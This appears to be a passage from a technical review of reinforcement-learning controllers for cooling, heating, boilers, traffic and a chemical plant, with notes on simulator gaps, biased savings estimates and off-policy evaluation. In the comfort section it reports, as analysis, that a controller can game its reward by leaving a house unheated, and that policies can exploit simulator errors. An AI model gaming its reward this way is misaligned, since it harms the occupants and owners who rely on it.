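The safety results are also weaker because the physical correction and the simulator use the same heat-balance equation, which treats the air in the hall as well mixed. The tests included changing loads and equipment that took time to reach its setpoints, but no hot spots of the kind that form behind a badly placed rack. Wang and colleagues built another version for uneven temperatures and tested it in a detailed airflow simulation of a hall with 299 servers. It saved about 14% of total power and almost always stayed within its limit, but its model had also learned from that simulation.

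The simulation-to-reality gap consists of the differences between a simulator and the real plant. A simulator may have the wrong parameters for a pump, or omit something important, such as air leaking between a hot aisle and a cold one. Training makes these errors more serious because the learner can exploit them.

Meta's pilot is good evidence against Zhan and colleagues' broad conclusion that this gap makes policies trained in simulators hardly usable in real data centres. The pilot may have succeeded partly because it controlled only one setpoint and left the rest to conventional loops. A policy that sets every fan and valve has many more ways to exploit an error in the simulator.

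Checking a simulator against past readings helps, but those readings mostly show how the plant responded to the old controller. A simulator can reproduce them well and still be wrong about how the plant would respond to the settings a new policy would choose. Ullah and colleagues found a related problem in their 2026 review: researchers rarely connect a prediction's accuracy to the energy it saves.

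An owner with a trustworthy simulator may not need RL. Jadhav and Liu (2026) argue that classical gradient-based optimization suits cooling systems with smooth physics, and that researchers have neglected it. Google's planner is nearly a counterexample to the claim of neglect, since it used a gradient method to improve its commands, but it relied on a model learned from data.

### A staged route to the plant

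*LC-Opt* (Naug, Guillen and colleagues, 2025) provides a simulator for testing controllers for liquid cooling in computers. It extends a digital twin, or detailed model, of the cooling system at Frontier, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. The controllers set coolant temperatures and flows, divide the coolant between groups of servers, and run the cooling towers.

In this simulator, the best RL design kept server temperatures between 20 and 40 °C for 96% of the time, compared with 77% for a rule-based controller, and used 13% less cooling tower power. With a different learning algorithm, the same design kept temperatures in range 84% of the time and used 5% less tower power than the rule-based controller. In one larger simulated system, the RL controller kept temperatures in range more often than the rule-based controller but used 2% more tower power. The rules came from a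 guideline that wasn't written for data centres, so they may be a weak baseline.

Naug and colleagues say the twin has been validated against Frontier's real operation. But they added the valves that divide coolant between groups of servers, so a match with Frontier's past behaviour can't confirm that those valves would work as simulated. When RL controlled the server cooling, temperatures were in range 77% of the time if it could use the valves, compared with 65% if it couldn't.

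Their plan for reaching a real data centre has four phases:

1. Train the policy in the simulator and develop safeguards that stop it from breaking temperature or power limits.
2. Test both the policy and the simulator's predictions on a smaller physical cooling system.
3. Run the policy in shadow mode at a real data centre and compare its decisions with those of the existing controller.
4. Give it supervised control of a small, non-critical part of the cooling, and expand from there.

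The physical test is the most useful addition to the usual sequence of simulation and shadow mode. Unlike shadow mode, it shows how equipment responds to the policy's commands. But a small rig can't reproduce everything in a full room. The rig Zhan and colleagues built had only one cooling unit, so it couldn't test how well a policy coordinates several.

Their trials in the working data centre resembled the fourth phase. Starting with four of the 11 units was sensible because the others could compensate for errors, but that compensation also made the trials a weak test of what would happen when the policy controlled all 11. Naug and colleagues present the phases after the simulator as future work. They don't specify how long each phase should last, or what result should stop a policy from moving on to the next.

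## Comfort as a constraint in occupied buildings

Comfort in an office or a home depends on how people feel, and two people in the same room can feel differently. Comfort can't be measured directly, as a data hall's temperature can, so the designer of a controller has to choose a proxy. A poor choice matters because the easiest way to save energy in an occupied building is often to make it less comfortable. In its trials, BCOOLER controlled the water supplied to buildings and left the rooms' thermostats alone, which avoided part of this problem.

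### Three ways to measure comfort

The simplest substitute for measuring comfort is a temperature band, such as 21 to 24 °C in working hours and a wider range at night. Software can check it every few minutes. But with a band, 21.1 °C counts as perfect and 20.9 °C as a failure, and the same limits apply to everyone in the room, even if they disagree about what is comfortable.

A comfort index takes more into account. The best known is the predicted mean vote (PMV), which the Danish engineer Ole Fanger published in 1970. It estimates the average vote of a large group of people on a scale from −3 (cold) through 0 (neutral) to +3 (hot). The calculation compares the heat a body produces with the heat it loses, using six inputs: air temperature, the temperature of surrounding surfaces, air speed, humidity, clothing and activity. A second formula converts the vote into the predicted percentage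 of dissatisfied people (PPD):

PPD = 100 − 95 exp(−0.03353 PMV⁴ − 0.2179 PMV²)

Even at a PMV of 0, the formula predicts that 5% of people will be dissatisfied. At +0.5 or −0.5 it predicts about 10%, which practitioners usually accept.

PMV leaves out differences between individuals, the temperatures people are used to, and whether they can open a window. Buildings also rarely measure clothing or activity, which PMV requires. In their Indiana house, Mulayim and colleagues assumed fixed values for the unknown inputs, so their PPD depended only on indoor temperature. Used this way, the index is little more than a temperature band with gradual limits.

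Some researchers try to learn each person's preferences instead. *From Thermal Preference Prediction to Adaptive Thermal Intervention* (2026) combines wearable sensors with RL, but its tests used an artificial environment built from the wearable data. They involved no heating equipment, so the efficiency scores don't measure energy savings.

The third substitute is a count of complaints or thermostat changes. It is the closest of the three to what the owner cares about, but it provides very little data. When there are no complaints or changes, people may be comfortable, or they may be out or have put on a jumper. Complaints are more useful for checking a controller than for training one.

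### How the weight picks the winner

Most RL controllers for buildings combine energy and discomfort in one reward:

reward = −energy − *w* × discomfort

The weight *w* sets how much energy the controller should spend to avoid a given amount of discomfort. Liebeskind, Bhend and colleagues (2026), in *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning*, studied its effect in a detailed simulation of a 192 m² house in Brussels, which has a heat pump and underfloor heating. They measured discomfort in degree-hours outside a temperature band, so three hours at 1 °C too cold count as 3. Over a 14-day test, the total to minimize is

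48*E* + *wC*

where *E* is electricity in kWh per square metre and *C* is the number of degree-hours. The table applies this formula to the average results of three policies. The lowest score in each of the last three columns wins.

| Policy | *E* | *C* | Score, *w* = 0.04 | Score, *w* = 0.5 | Score, *w* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heating off | 0 | 2,390 | **95.6** | 1,195 | 4,780 |
| RL, trained with *w* = 2 | 2.11 | 13.06 | 101.8 | **107.8** | 127.4 |
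| MPC with a very heavy penalty | 2.30 | 4.34 | 110.6 | 112.6 | **119.1** |

The RL policy uses less electricity than MPC but accumulates more degree-hours outside the comfort band. It scores better than MPC when the weight on discomfort is 0.5 and worse when the weight is 2, with the ranking changing at about 1.05. The house and the policies are the same in both columns. At a weight of 0.04, switching the heating off scores better than either policy, although it leaves the house about 7 °C outside the band on average. If the owner wanted a warm house, a controller that did this would be gaming its reward, even though every meter was accurate.

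Such low weights caused this behaviour in the simulations too, where the weighted version of MPC didn't heat the house at all until the weight reached between 0.07 and 0.11. Energy use then rose quickly up to a weight of about 0.4, and slowly after that. At a weight of 2, MPC and two RL algorithms differed by at most 2% in energy use. Replacing that weight with a supposedly hard limit raised energy use by 7% for MPC and by about 30% for RL. The treatment of comfort therefore mattered more than the choice of algorithm, yet researchers often choose the weight by trial and error. Liebeskind and colleagues cite a review of 79 RL studies that found 68 reward structures with weights chosen this way.

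In the RL version, the hard limit also ended up acting as another fixed weight. The simulated house had no cooling and could start a test outside the band, so no controller could avoid every violation. As a result, the Lagrange multiplier kept rising in all ten training runs until it reached 100, the ceiling the designers had chosen, and that ceiling became the weight.

Better comfort doesn't always require more energy. MPC with the heavy penalty used less energy and caused less discomfort than the house's standard controller, which used 2.50 kWh per square metre and had 59 degree-hours of discomfort. About half of the standard controller's discomfort came in the two hours after the band changed, because it didn't heat the house in advance. These results come from one simulated house with perfect weather forecasts, but they show why a saving is hard to interpret without a measure of comfort.

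### A month in an occupied house

The trial in Indiana shows the same problem with real occupants. Mulayim and colleagues calculated the savings in two ways. The first adjusts only for outdoor temperature, so it includes energy saved by letting the house get colder. The second adjusts for the difference between indoor and outdoor temperature, which excludes those savings.

| | Constant setpoint | MPC | RL |
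|---|---|---|---|
| Average indoor temperature | 19.9 °C | 19.1 °C | 18.3 °C |
| Average PPD | 7.3% | 9.9% | 13.5% |
| Saving, with credit for a colder house | – | 18.1% | 20.9% |
| Saving, without that credit | – | 11.3% | 8.0% |

RL does better on the first calculation and worse on the second, but neither difference is statistically significant. More than half of RL's apparent saving seems to have come from a colder house. The occupants had asked for 18 °C from midnight to 6 a.m. and 20 °C otherwise, an average of 19.5 °C.

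The two controllers also weighed comfort differently. Every 12 hours, MPC searched for the lowest discomfort penalty that would keep the predicted PPD below 10%, then raised it by day and lowered it at night. RL used a fixed penalty of $3 per degree-hour. The trial therefore varied both the algorithm and the comfort setting, which Liebeskind and colleagues identify as a general weakness of comparisons between RL and MPC. The controllers also ran in different winters, MPC in early 2023 and RL in early 2025.

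The RL controller performed worst in its first days. It began by imitating the old thermostat control from logs, which was meant to give it a safe start, but the comfort weight it learned from those logs was close to zero. The house became cold, and the occupants first complained on the second day. Updates every two hours on the first day raised the weight to about one, and later updates raised it further, but the occupants had already felt the cold by the time the problem was corrected.

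The other two complaints, on 13 and 15 February, are harder to explain, because the house was at 18 °C both times, the temperature the occupants had said they preferred for that hour. A controller judged on how close it kept the house to that temperature would have scored perfectly.

A separate safety layer blocked any setpoint below 17 °C, for both RL and MPC. This was a sensible protection against a dangerously cold house, but it could not prevent complaints at 18 °C. The learned model of the house also drifted until it implied that sunshine cooled the rooms. Mulayim and colleagues credit the model's simple physical structure with keeping the controller's behaviour reasonable anyway. They also warn that a network fault can stop a command from reaching the thermostat while the software records it as carried out. The learner then trains on a setpoint change that never happened. Their remedy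 is to read the setpoint back from the thermostat before using the data.

### Trials in other offices and homes

*Lessons learned from field demonstrations of model predictive control and reinforcement learning* (Khabbazi, Pergantis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 104 papers on heating and cooling trials in real buildings, of which only 16 tested RL. The table lists some of the more informative of these RL trials, plus two later ones in homes.

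| Place and publication year | Space | Days | Reported result | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pittsburgh, 2019 | One-storey office | 78 | 16.7% less energy | Measured |
| Pittsburgh, 2020 | University conference room | 21 | 16.7% less energy | Measured |
| Nashville, 2022 | Three-storey mixed-use building | 365 | 13.1–14.3% less energy | Measured |
| Dübendorf, Switzerland, 2024 | Office in a research building | 49 | 68% fewer temperature violations, similar energy | Simulated |
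| Syracuse, New York, 2024 | University office, RL and MPC | 25–27 | 18–38.6% less energy | Measured |
| Dübendorf, Switzerland, 2025 | Apartment in a research building | 30 | 26–32% less energy | Measured |
| Indiana, 2025 | Occupied 208 m² house | 30 | 20.9% less energy | Measured |

In the first Pittsburgh trial, Zhiang Zhang and colleagues trained a controller in a detailed energy model of the office and then connected it to the radiant heating. The second trial tested Gnu-RL, which Chen and colleagues first described in 2019. Like the Indiana controller, Gnu-RL plans with a small learned model and starts by imitating the existing control, so it needs no simulator. The identical savings are a coincidence, since the two trials used different equipment and methods.

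Mulayim and colleagues planned to use Gnu-RL in a house in Indiana but found it unworkable there, so they modified it heavily to make their own controller.

The year-long trial in Nashville is probably the strongest evidence in the table because it covered every season and compared RL with measured operation of the same building. Its energy saving is also the lowest listed. In the Dübendorf office, RL improved comfort but left energy use about the same, so that trial would look like a failure in a table that listed only energy savings.

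The Syracuse trial compared RL directly with MPC in an office. Mulayim and colleagues, describing what appears to be the same study, report savings of over 50% for the best MPC controller and 48% for RL. Khabbazi and colleagues list savings of 18 to 38.6%. The two accounts may use different baselines, a choice that readers seldom see but that would have a large effect here. Either way, the best MPC controller and RL performed similarly, as they did in Indiana. When controllers failed in the office, the cause was often a communication fault rather than the algorithm.

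Hot water raises a similar comfort problem, because a shower can run cold even when the tank's average temperature is acceptable. Kazmi and colleagues reported in 2018 that RL cut the energy used for hot water by about 20% in 32 Dutch houses, with no loss of comfort. That is many more homes than in any other trial described here, but a hot-water tank is much simpler to control than a building.

### Heat from the room next door

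When a controller runs only one room in a larger building, the savings measured in that room can also overstate the savings for the whole building. If the controller lets a conference room cool down in winter, heat flows in from the rooms around it, and their heaters use more energy. A meter on the conference room doesn't record that extra energy.

Khabbazi and Kircher (2026), in *Small HVAC Control Demonstrations in Larger Buildings Often Overestimate Savings*, worked out the size of this error. For one controlled zone with one neighbour, and a price of heat that is the same in both, it is

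error = *k* × ∫ price × (normal temperature − new temperature) dt

where *k* measures how easily heat passes through the wall between them. If the price changes slowly, the error divided by the true saving is simply *k* divided by the same measure for the zone's outside walls. A room with no outside walls produces no true saving at all, because every unit of heat it avoids using comes from a neighbour.

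In one simulation of a building over five cold days, advanced control was used in a quarter of the floor area. Heating that quarter cost $8.34 instead of $10.17, an apparent saving of 18%. But heating the rest of the building cost $1.21 more, so the true saving was $0.62, or 1.5% of the whole building's bill.

*Adjacent Heat Transfer Effects Can Bias Savings Estimates* (Khabbazi and Kircher, 2026) describes a longer simulation, of a two-storey house over a 90-day heating season, with MPC on the ground floor only. When electricity prices varied by time of day, the ground floor appeared to save $103, but the whole house saved $62. With a flat price, the figures were $83 and $29. The error was smaller with varying prices because much of the saving came from heating the ground floor while electricity was cheap, and that saving is real. Both studies used predictive control, but the same error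 could affect RL controllers, because heat flows through a wall in the same way whatever algorithm sets the thermostat.

Cooling from neighbouring rooms may have contributed to Gnu-RL's 16.7% saving in a conference room. It did if the room ran warmer than before while the building needed cooling, but the figure is unaffected if the room's average temperature stayed the same. Among the field papers on commercial buildings in the 2025 review, 46 controlled only part of a building, and none of them explicitly corrected for this effect.

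Khabbazi and colleagues also found that savings in the field trials tended to be higher when researchers compared a real trial with a simulated baseline, and when the trial lasted less than a week. In homes, average cost savings were 57% in trials shorter than a week and 22% in longer ones. In a short trial, the new controller can use heat that the old controller left in the walls and furniture, then leave them colder for the old controller to reheat.

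They then kept only the trials with a measured baseline, control of all or most of a building, and at least seven days of operation. Only 29% of the papers met these criteria. In those papers, the average energy saving, giving longer trials more weight, was 22% in homes and 15% in commercial buildings. These averages cover both MPC and RL, but most of the trials used MPC. Only 9% of all the papers gave a confidence interval, so the Indiana study is unusual in reporting the uncertainty of its savings.

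### How few studies leave simulation

In July 2026, Otoo, Lu and colleagues reported in *AI-driven HVAC control optimisation for enhancing energy efficiency and indoor environmental quality* that 8 of 130 studies, or 6%, had progressed to a test in a building or on a physical testbed. But one of the eight ran on BOPTEST, which is a simulator, also used by Liebeskind and colleagues. Only four of the eight used RL, including the one on BOPTEST. Khabbazi and colleagues found a similar share in a larger search, with 4% of 2,892 papers on MPC and RL for buildings focusing on field trials.

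The studies that Otoo and colleagues reviewed, most of them simulations, reported average energy savings of 40%, far above the 15 to 22% from the more reliable field trials. The two reviews cover different methods and baselines, so the gap doesn't directly measure how much simulations overestimate savings. Still, a real building will probably save less than 40%.

Safety is one reason there are few field trials. *The Smart Buildings Control Suite* (2024), which offers simulators for this research, calls training directly on a real building "inefficient, dangerous and impractical", but that is too strong as a general rule. An RL controller in a Belgian test room learned from 15 days of live operation, and the Indiana controller started from old logs without a simulator. Both had few settings to choose, which limited the harm they could do while learning.

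Cost may be the bigger obstacle in homes. Mulayim and colleagues estimate that one day of an engineer's time in the United States could cost more than $1,000, which is as much as a typical home's energy savings over several years. Only 13 of the 104 field papers discussed what the controller cost to install or run.

Companies that sell building controls also publish savings figures. The 2025 review covers only peer-reviewed papers, so its averages don't support a figure that appears only in a vendor's brochure. Such a figure remains a claim until the vendor discloses the baseline, which part of the building was controlled, how long the trial lasted, and the indoor temperatures before and after.

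## Control of chemical plants, boilers and vehicles

In a chemical plant, a boiler or a car, a bad command can damage equipment or injure someone, whereas in an office it makes people cold. It therefore matters how much authority the learned controller has. When a controller chooses setpoints, as BCOOLER did, the equipment's own control loops still operate beneath it. No such loop corrects the mistakes of a controller that positions a valve itself, so the next protection may be an alarm or an emergency shutdown.

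Yokogawa (2022), a Japanese maker of industrial control systems, similarly distinguishes between AI that suggests target values to operators, AI that enters those values itself, and AI that sets the valves directly. The table shows the authority that three systems had: DeepThermal in coal-fired power stations, CIRCLES on a Tennessee motorway, and FKDPP in a Japanese chemical plant.

| System | What the learner chooses | What carries out the choice | What people do |
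|---|---|---|---|
| DeepThermal | 30 to 50 boiler settings | The operators | Decide whether to follow each recommendation |
| CIRCLES | Cruise-control speed and following gap | The car's own cruise control | Steer, and switch the system on and off |
| FKDPP | The positions of two valves | The valves | Monitor, and switch the system off if necessary |

The system with the most direct control operated only two valves. Another system had the most settings but did not control any of them directly.

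### Advice for coal-fired boilers

In a coal-fired power station, mills grind the coal to powder, and fans blow it into the furnace with air through 20 to 48 openings. Too little air leaves some coal unburnt, while too much carries heat up the chimney. Zhan, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *DeepThermal*, used offline RL to find better settings for the valves and dampers. (Zhan later led the trial of offline RL in a Chinese data centre.) The reward was

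0.8 × combustion efficiency + 0.2 × reduction in nitrogen oxides

Separate costs penalized violations of limits on quantities such as power output, furnace pressure and temperature. Experts chose the weight of each cost, and a Lagrange multiplier kept the expected weighted total below a threshold. This constraint still lets a policy break one limit more often if it breaks another less often. Because it applies only to an expected total, it also allows occasional violations, even of the rule that furnace pressure must stay slightly below outside pressure so that flames and hot gas don't escape.

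The logs covered one to two years of operation, with a record every 20 to 30 seconds. Zhan and colleagues trained a neural network on them to simulate the boiler, then used both the real records and the simulated ones to train the policy. They took two precautions against errors in the simulator. First, they added small random changes to the simulator's inputs and discarded any step for which its predictions changed a lot. Second, they reduced the reward for situations that were rare in the logs, dividing it by

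1 + κ × (density threshold − estimated density)

For example, with κ = 5 and a density 0.2 below the threshold, the reward is halved. Dividing the reward only works as a penalty when rewards are positive, as they are in DeepThermal. Dividing a negative reward, such as minus the energy used, would make unfamiliar actions look better.

The paper describes DeepThermal as "successfully deployed" in four Chinese power stations, where it advised human operators. A screen showed each current setting above the recommended one, with colours marking the larger differences. Operators decided what to change and made the changes themselves. They and the plant's existing controls remained the main protection against a dangerous recommendation.

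Zhan and colleagues tested it by having operators follow its recommendations for an hour or two. In six tests at two stations, the largest increase in efficiency over the starting value ranged from 0.31 to 0.65 percentage points. In one test, efficiency rose from 93.34% to 93.99%, while nitrogen oxides fell from about 128 to 119 mg per cubic metre. The paper estimates that a 0.5% improvement, if it lasted, would save a 600 MW unit over 4,000 tons of coal a year.

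The comparison is weak, however. There was no control group, so changes in the coal, or the extra attention that operators pay during a test, could explain some of the improvement. Reporting the largest increase also exaggerates the effect, because efficiency fluctuates. If a boiler's efficiency varied randomly around a constant average, with a standard deviation of 0.2 points, the highest of 60 independent readings would typically be about 0.46 points above that average. Real readings a minute apart are not independent, so the exaggeration would be smaller, but it could still account for much of a 0.5-point gain.

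Other measurements do suggest a real improvement. In one test, the carbon left in the ash fell from 0.56% to 0.38%, and in another, the exhaust gas temperature fell from 136.7 to 128.1 °C. But engineers often calculate a boiler's efficiency from these losses, so these measurements may not be independent evidence.

The controller could also improve efficiency while worsening something else the owner cares about. Its reward can rise even if nitrogen oxide emissions increase, provided efficiency improves enough, although emissions stayed level or fell in the reported tests. Cooler exhaust wastes less heat, but if it gets too cool, sulphuric acid condenses and corrodes the ducts, which an hour-long test would not reveal.

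Zhan and colleagues planned to retrain the policy every few months as the equipment aged, but their tests don't show whether the gains lasted. The 2024 review describes DeepThermal as deployed, but operators may have stopped following its advice by then.

### Speed settings on a motorway

Dense traffic often forms stop-and-go waves without any accident or roadworks. One driver brakes, the next brakes a little harder, and cars further back come to a stop. An automated car can weaken the wave by slowing early and leaving room ahead, so that it doesn't have to brake sharply. In November 2022, the CIRCLES consortium tested this with 100 cars on Interstate 24 near Nashville.

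*Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes two layers of control. A central planner used live traffic data to suggest a speed to each car, and software in the car controlled how it followed the suggestion. The learned version of this software adjusted the car's adaptive cruise control, which holds a chosen speed but slows down to keep a gap from the car in front. It set the maximum speed and selected a gap of roughly 1.2, 1.5 or 2.0 seconds. A computer applied these settings by electronically pressing the buttons on the steering wheel.

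The reward at each step was

1 − c₁ × acceleration² − c₂ × (speed − planned speed)² − c₃ × average fuel use − c₄ × (1 if the gap is too short or too long)

The fuel figure came from a mathematical model of the vehicles, and the controller was trained in simulation. On the road, its input showed whether a car was within about 80 metres but not how far away the car was. The controller therefore could not measure the gap that its reward penalized, and relied on the cruise control to keep a safe distance.

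The software also limited the speed setting to between 15 mph below and 5 mph above the car's average speed over the last second. The setting also had to be between 20 and 73 mph, on a road with a 70 mph speed limit.

The software controlled the Nissans and Cadillacs through their cruise-control settings, which was less precise but kept the manufacturer's protection in place. The Toyotas had a different interface that accepted acceleration commands, which gave the software much more control over the car. Lee and colleagues explain that a controller of this kind has to ignore the car's own acceleration commands, including those from its safety systems, so they had to add their own safety software to prevent rear-end collisions.

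In both cases, a driver sat behind the wheel and switched the system on and off like ordinary cruise control. *Enabling Mixed Autonomy Traffic Control* (Nice, Bunting and colleagues, 2023) also describes a central server that monitored the cars and controlled which ones could use the experimental software.

Some accounts exaggerate the role of RL. *Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers* (2024) describes the experiment as a test of RL controllers on 100 vehicles. But according to *Design, Preparation, and Execution of the 100-AV Field Test*, the cars used various control algorithms, and Lee and colleagues chose the learned controller only for the cars with cruise-control settings. An early Vanderbilt University announcement, *Circles Consortium concluded 5-day open-track study using I-24 Motion Testbed*, mentions 100 Nissan Rogues, but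 the technical papers list three makes.

The number of cars influencing traffic at any moment was also well below 100. Nice and colleagues report that the fleet drove 22,752 miles in five days, but at most 58 cars were controlling their speed in the inbound traffic at once. On the last morning, control vehicles made up 2.0 to 2.7% of the traffic, which is consistent with their report that one passed every 22 seconds, or about 164 an hour among 6,000 to 8,000 vehicles. Vanderbilt University's *CIRCLES* page says the experiment showed that a few automated vehicles, about 5% of the total, can smooth traffic waves. That share is closer to the one in an earlier test on a closed ring road, which had one automated car among 21.

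Evidence that the learned controller saved fuel comes mainly from simulation. Lichtlé, Jang and colleagues (2024), in *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, replayed recorded drives from the same motorway and found fuel savings of over 15% with 4% of vehicles automated in traffic with many waves. The controller's effect on the real road is hard to isolate because traffic differs from one morning to the next and the team ran tens of software versions in five days. Nice and colleagues evaluated the fleet and its equipment, but explicitly not the algorithms.

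A single-car test during the same week gives more direct evidence that smoothing can work. *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (2023) describes how a Toyota drove in dense traffic for 40 minutes on 16 November while roadside cameras recorded the cars around it. The journal version reports that the car reduced the swings in speed and dissipated stop-and-go waves. But engineers had designed that controller by hand, so the result supports smoothing traffic with automated cars more than it supports RL.

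Smoother driving can reduce road capacity. The reward penalized gaps outside a permitted range, but within that range it did not directly penalize longer gaps, which made it easier to avoid braking. If cars 5 metres long travel at 30 mph, a lane carries about 2,290 cars an hour with gaps of 1.2 seconds, but only about 1,520 with gaps of 2.0 seconds. If only 2.5% of the cars use the longer gap, capacity falls by about 1%, and preventing a jam could easily make up for that. If most cars used it, fuel use per mile might improve while the queue to enter the motorway got longer.

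The team partly guarded against this when choosing a controller by measuring throughput and average speed in simulation as well as fuel economy. They compared 12 vehicle controllers, each with two versions of the planner. But other drivers also move into long gaps, which can disrupt traffic in the lane they leave. Lichtlé and colleagues trained in a one-lane simulation. Their results held up when they added lane changes, but measuring fuel use in one lane would not capture disruption in the next.

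The consortium published its main technical articles in a journal issue in February 2025. Nice and colleagues consider five days too short and want future deployments to last months or years. Since the experiment, other researchers have used RL to set variable speed limits on a real road. A posted limit is also a setpoint, but human drivers still control the cars.

### Two valves on a distillation column

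FKDPP (Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming) had more direct control than either of the other learned controllers. Yokogawa developed the RL algorithm with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology. It controls part of a plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, that purifies butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber. JSR owned the plant during the first test, and ENEOS Materials took it over in April 2022.

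A distillation column separates liquids by heating them, since the liquid with the lower boiling point evaporates more easily. In this column the boiling points are close together, and changes in the liquid level can spoil the product. The column uses waste heat from elsewhere in the plant and steam, which costs money. Rain or snow can suddenly upset the balance. PID loops and advanced process control, which uses a model to adjust their setpoints, had not controlled this part of the process well enough, so operators adjusted two valves by hand about every 15 minutes.

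Yokogawa trained the policy in a simulator of the plant. Engineers then compared its decisions with past records and live data, and asked experienced operators whether they agreed. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, which Yokogawa sponsored, reports that operators next entered the recommended valve settings by hand for six months. This stage tested how the real column responded to the policy's choices while a person could still refuse each one. After that, the policy moved the valves itself.

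Fixed rules limited what the policy could command, and the plant's alarms and interlocks stayed active. An interlock blocks an operation unless certain conditions hold, such as preventing a heater from starting when there is no liquid to heat. The control system also worked with separate emergency shutdown and fire protection equipment, and operators could stop the AI and return to normal control. Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS Materials, told a 2026 conference that the AI "was never the only safety barrier". These protections are designed to prevent accidents, so a policy could still waste steam or make impure butadiene without triggering any of them.

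The policy controlled the valves for 840 consecutive hours, from 17 January to 21 February 2022. Yokogawa reports that all the product met its specification and that "basically, no human intervention was required". Sakura said that nobody took over manually. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, however, a member of the plant's staff recalls several phone calls from operators asking whether they could stop the AI, because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of.

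After nearly a year of testing, Yokogawa (2023) announced that ENEOS Materials would formally adopt the system. It had worked through temperature changes of about 40 °C between winter and summer, and had cut steam use by 40% compared with manual control. According to a footnote, the 40% refers to the steam previously used to maintain the liquid level. If that was, for example, a tenth of the column's steam, the total saving would be 4%. Yokogawa gives neither the amount of steam nor the dates of the baseline, so outsiders can't check the figure or tell how much the saving was worth. The comparison also can't separate the benefit of RL from that of automating a tedious job, since the alternative was a person adjusting valves every 15 minutes.

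The reward is unpublished too, although Takamitsu Matsubara, a professor at the Nara institute, calls reward design the key to RL. The announced aims are making good product, keeping the level steady and using as much waste heat as possible. A reward that gave too much weight to saving steam could lead to poor separation, with impure product or butadiene lost in the leftover liquid. The product checks rule out impure product during the tests. Yokogawa also reports a high yield, which would rule out the loss of butadiene, but gives no figure.

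It is unclear how well a single trained policy works after the plant changes. Yokogawa lists as a benefit that the same model remained in use after modifications during a maintenance shutdown. But its later account describes a new, more stable version that started in April 2022, after a shutdown. Both accounts could be true if they refer to different shutdowns. Otherwise, the first is wrong.

Control Global reports that the plant's owner said at an event held by the supplier that the system has run for more than four years without problems caused by the model. An owner would be unlikely to keep using a controller for that long if it regularly spoiled the product, so the four years of use are better evidence of reliability than of a 40% saving. The plant's staff say the current policy keeps the level within 5% of its target, and they have been working on a new one to keep it within about 2%.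 They would also like to use the method in the next stage of production, where butadiene becomes rubber, but expect that to be harder.

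## Judging a controller from logged data before it acts

Before FKDPP moved a valve in Yokkaichi, engineers compared its decisions with past records. Such a comparison shows where a new policy, called the target policy, would have acted differently, but not how much energy the plant would then have used. Off-policy evaluation tries to estimate this from the log alone.

Evaluating a policy from logged data is easier than finding the best one. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of theory, notes that evaluation requires data only on the situations that the policy would reach. But a policy that saves energy often does so by taking the plant into conditions that the old controller avoided, so the logs may lack the data needed to evaluate it.

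### Reweighting the log

Suppose the old controller chose at random between two setpoints, picking the warmer one a quarter of the time, and the new policy would always pick the warmer one. The records with the warmer setpoint show what would happen under the new policy, but they make up only a quarter of the log, so importance sampling counts each of them four times.

The same idea works for a sequence of decisions, called a trajectory. Its probability depends on the policy's choices and on how the plant responds. The plant responds to a command in the same way whichever policy sent it, so the plant's part cancels when we divide the trajectory's probability under the target policy π by its probability under the behaviour policy μ. What remains is a weight for each trajectory:

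w = [π(a₁|s₁) / μ(a₁|s₁)] × … × [π(a_T|s_T) / μ(a_T|s_T)]

With *n* trajectories and returns G, the estimate is

V_IS = (1/n) Σ wG

Importance sampling needs no model of the plant, and its estimate is correct on average if the logged probabilities are known. But the estimate may depend on only a few trajectories. Suppose the new policy is deterministic, so it always makes the same choice in a given state, and it agrees with the logged decision with probability 0.8 at each of 18 steps. A single disagreement gives a trajectory a weight of zero, because the new policy would never have produced it. The chance of 18 agreements in a row is 0.8¹⁸, or about 0.018, so only about 18 of 1,000 trajectories would contribute to the estimate.

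In a chiller plant, 18 five-minute steps last an hour and a half. Over a whole day, the chance of a complete match would be about 1 in 10²⁸. Over BCOOLER's 15-minute window it would be 51%, but a window that short tests only the first 15 minutes after the new policy takes over from the old one.

The number of matches also varies by chance. Each matching trajectory in the example has a weight of about 56, and it would be unremarkable to find 14 or 22 of them. If every trajectory used exactly 100 kWh, importance sampling would estimate 78 kWh with 14 matches and 122 kWh with 22. Weighted importance sampling fixes this by dividing by the sum of the weights:

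V_WIS = Σ wG / Σ w

This gives 100 kWh in both cases. It is slightly biased in small samples but usually much steadier. A third version, per-decision importance sampling, weights each reward using only the decisions made up to that point, since later decisions can't affect that reward. In the example, about 800 trajectories contribute to the estimate for the first step and 18 to the estimate for the last.

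The effective sample size measures how much data an estimate really uses:

effective sample size = (Σ w)² / Σ w²

The effective sample size for 18 equal weights and 982 zeros is 18. If one of the 18 weights were a hundred times each of the others, it would be 1.4. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2019), in *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare*, report that a log of 3,855 patients had an effective sample size of a few dozen when used to evaluate one sepsis policy, which is part of why estimates for such policies are disputed. They conclude that such evaluation is most reliable for policies that refine existing practice.

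Because the formula uses only the weights, an owner can calculate it before looking at any outcomes. *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (2026) recommends using it to rank estimates by risk in advance. A high value can be misleading, although a low one is a clear sign of risk. In a simulation with 64 decisions, Rawat calculated that the variance of the weights was about 5.8 billion. When he estimated it from 100,000 simulated episodes instead, the result was lower than for 32 decisions, even though the true variance grows with the number of decisions. The trajectories with enormous weights were too rare to appear in the sample.

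### What has to be true of the log

Importance sampling requires overlap, which means that in every state the new policy would reach, the old policy must have had some chance of taking the same action. It also requires that there be no hidden confounding, that is, the log must include everything that influenced both the decision and the outcome. Gottesman and colleagues give the example of very sick patients who receive fluids earlier and still do worse. If the log doesn't fully record how sick they were, early fluids look harmful. In a building, an operator might start a second chiller whenever a large event is booked. If the log doesn't include bookings, the chiller seems to cause energy use that was due to the crowd.

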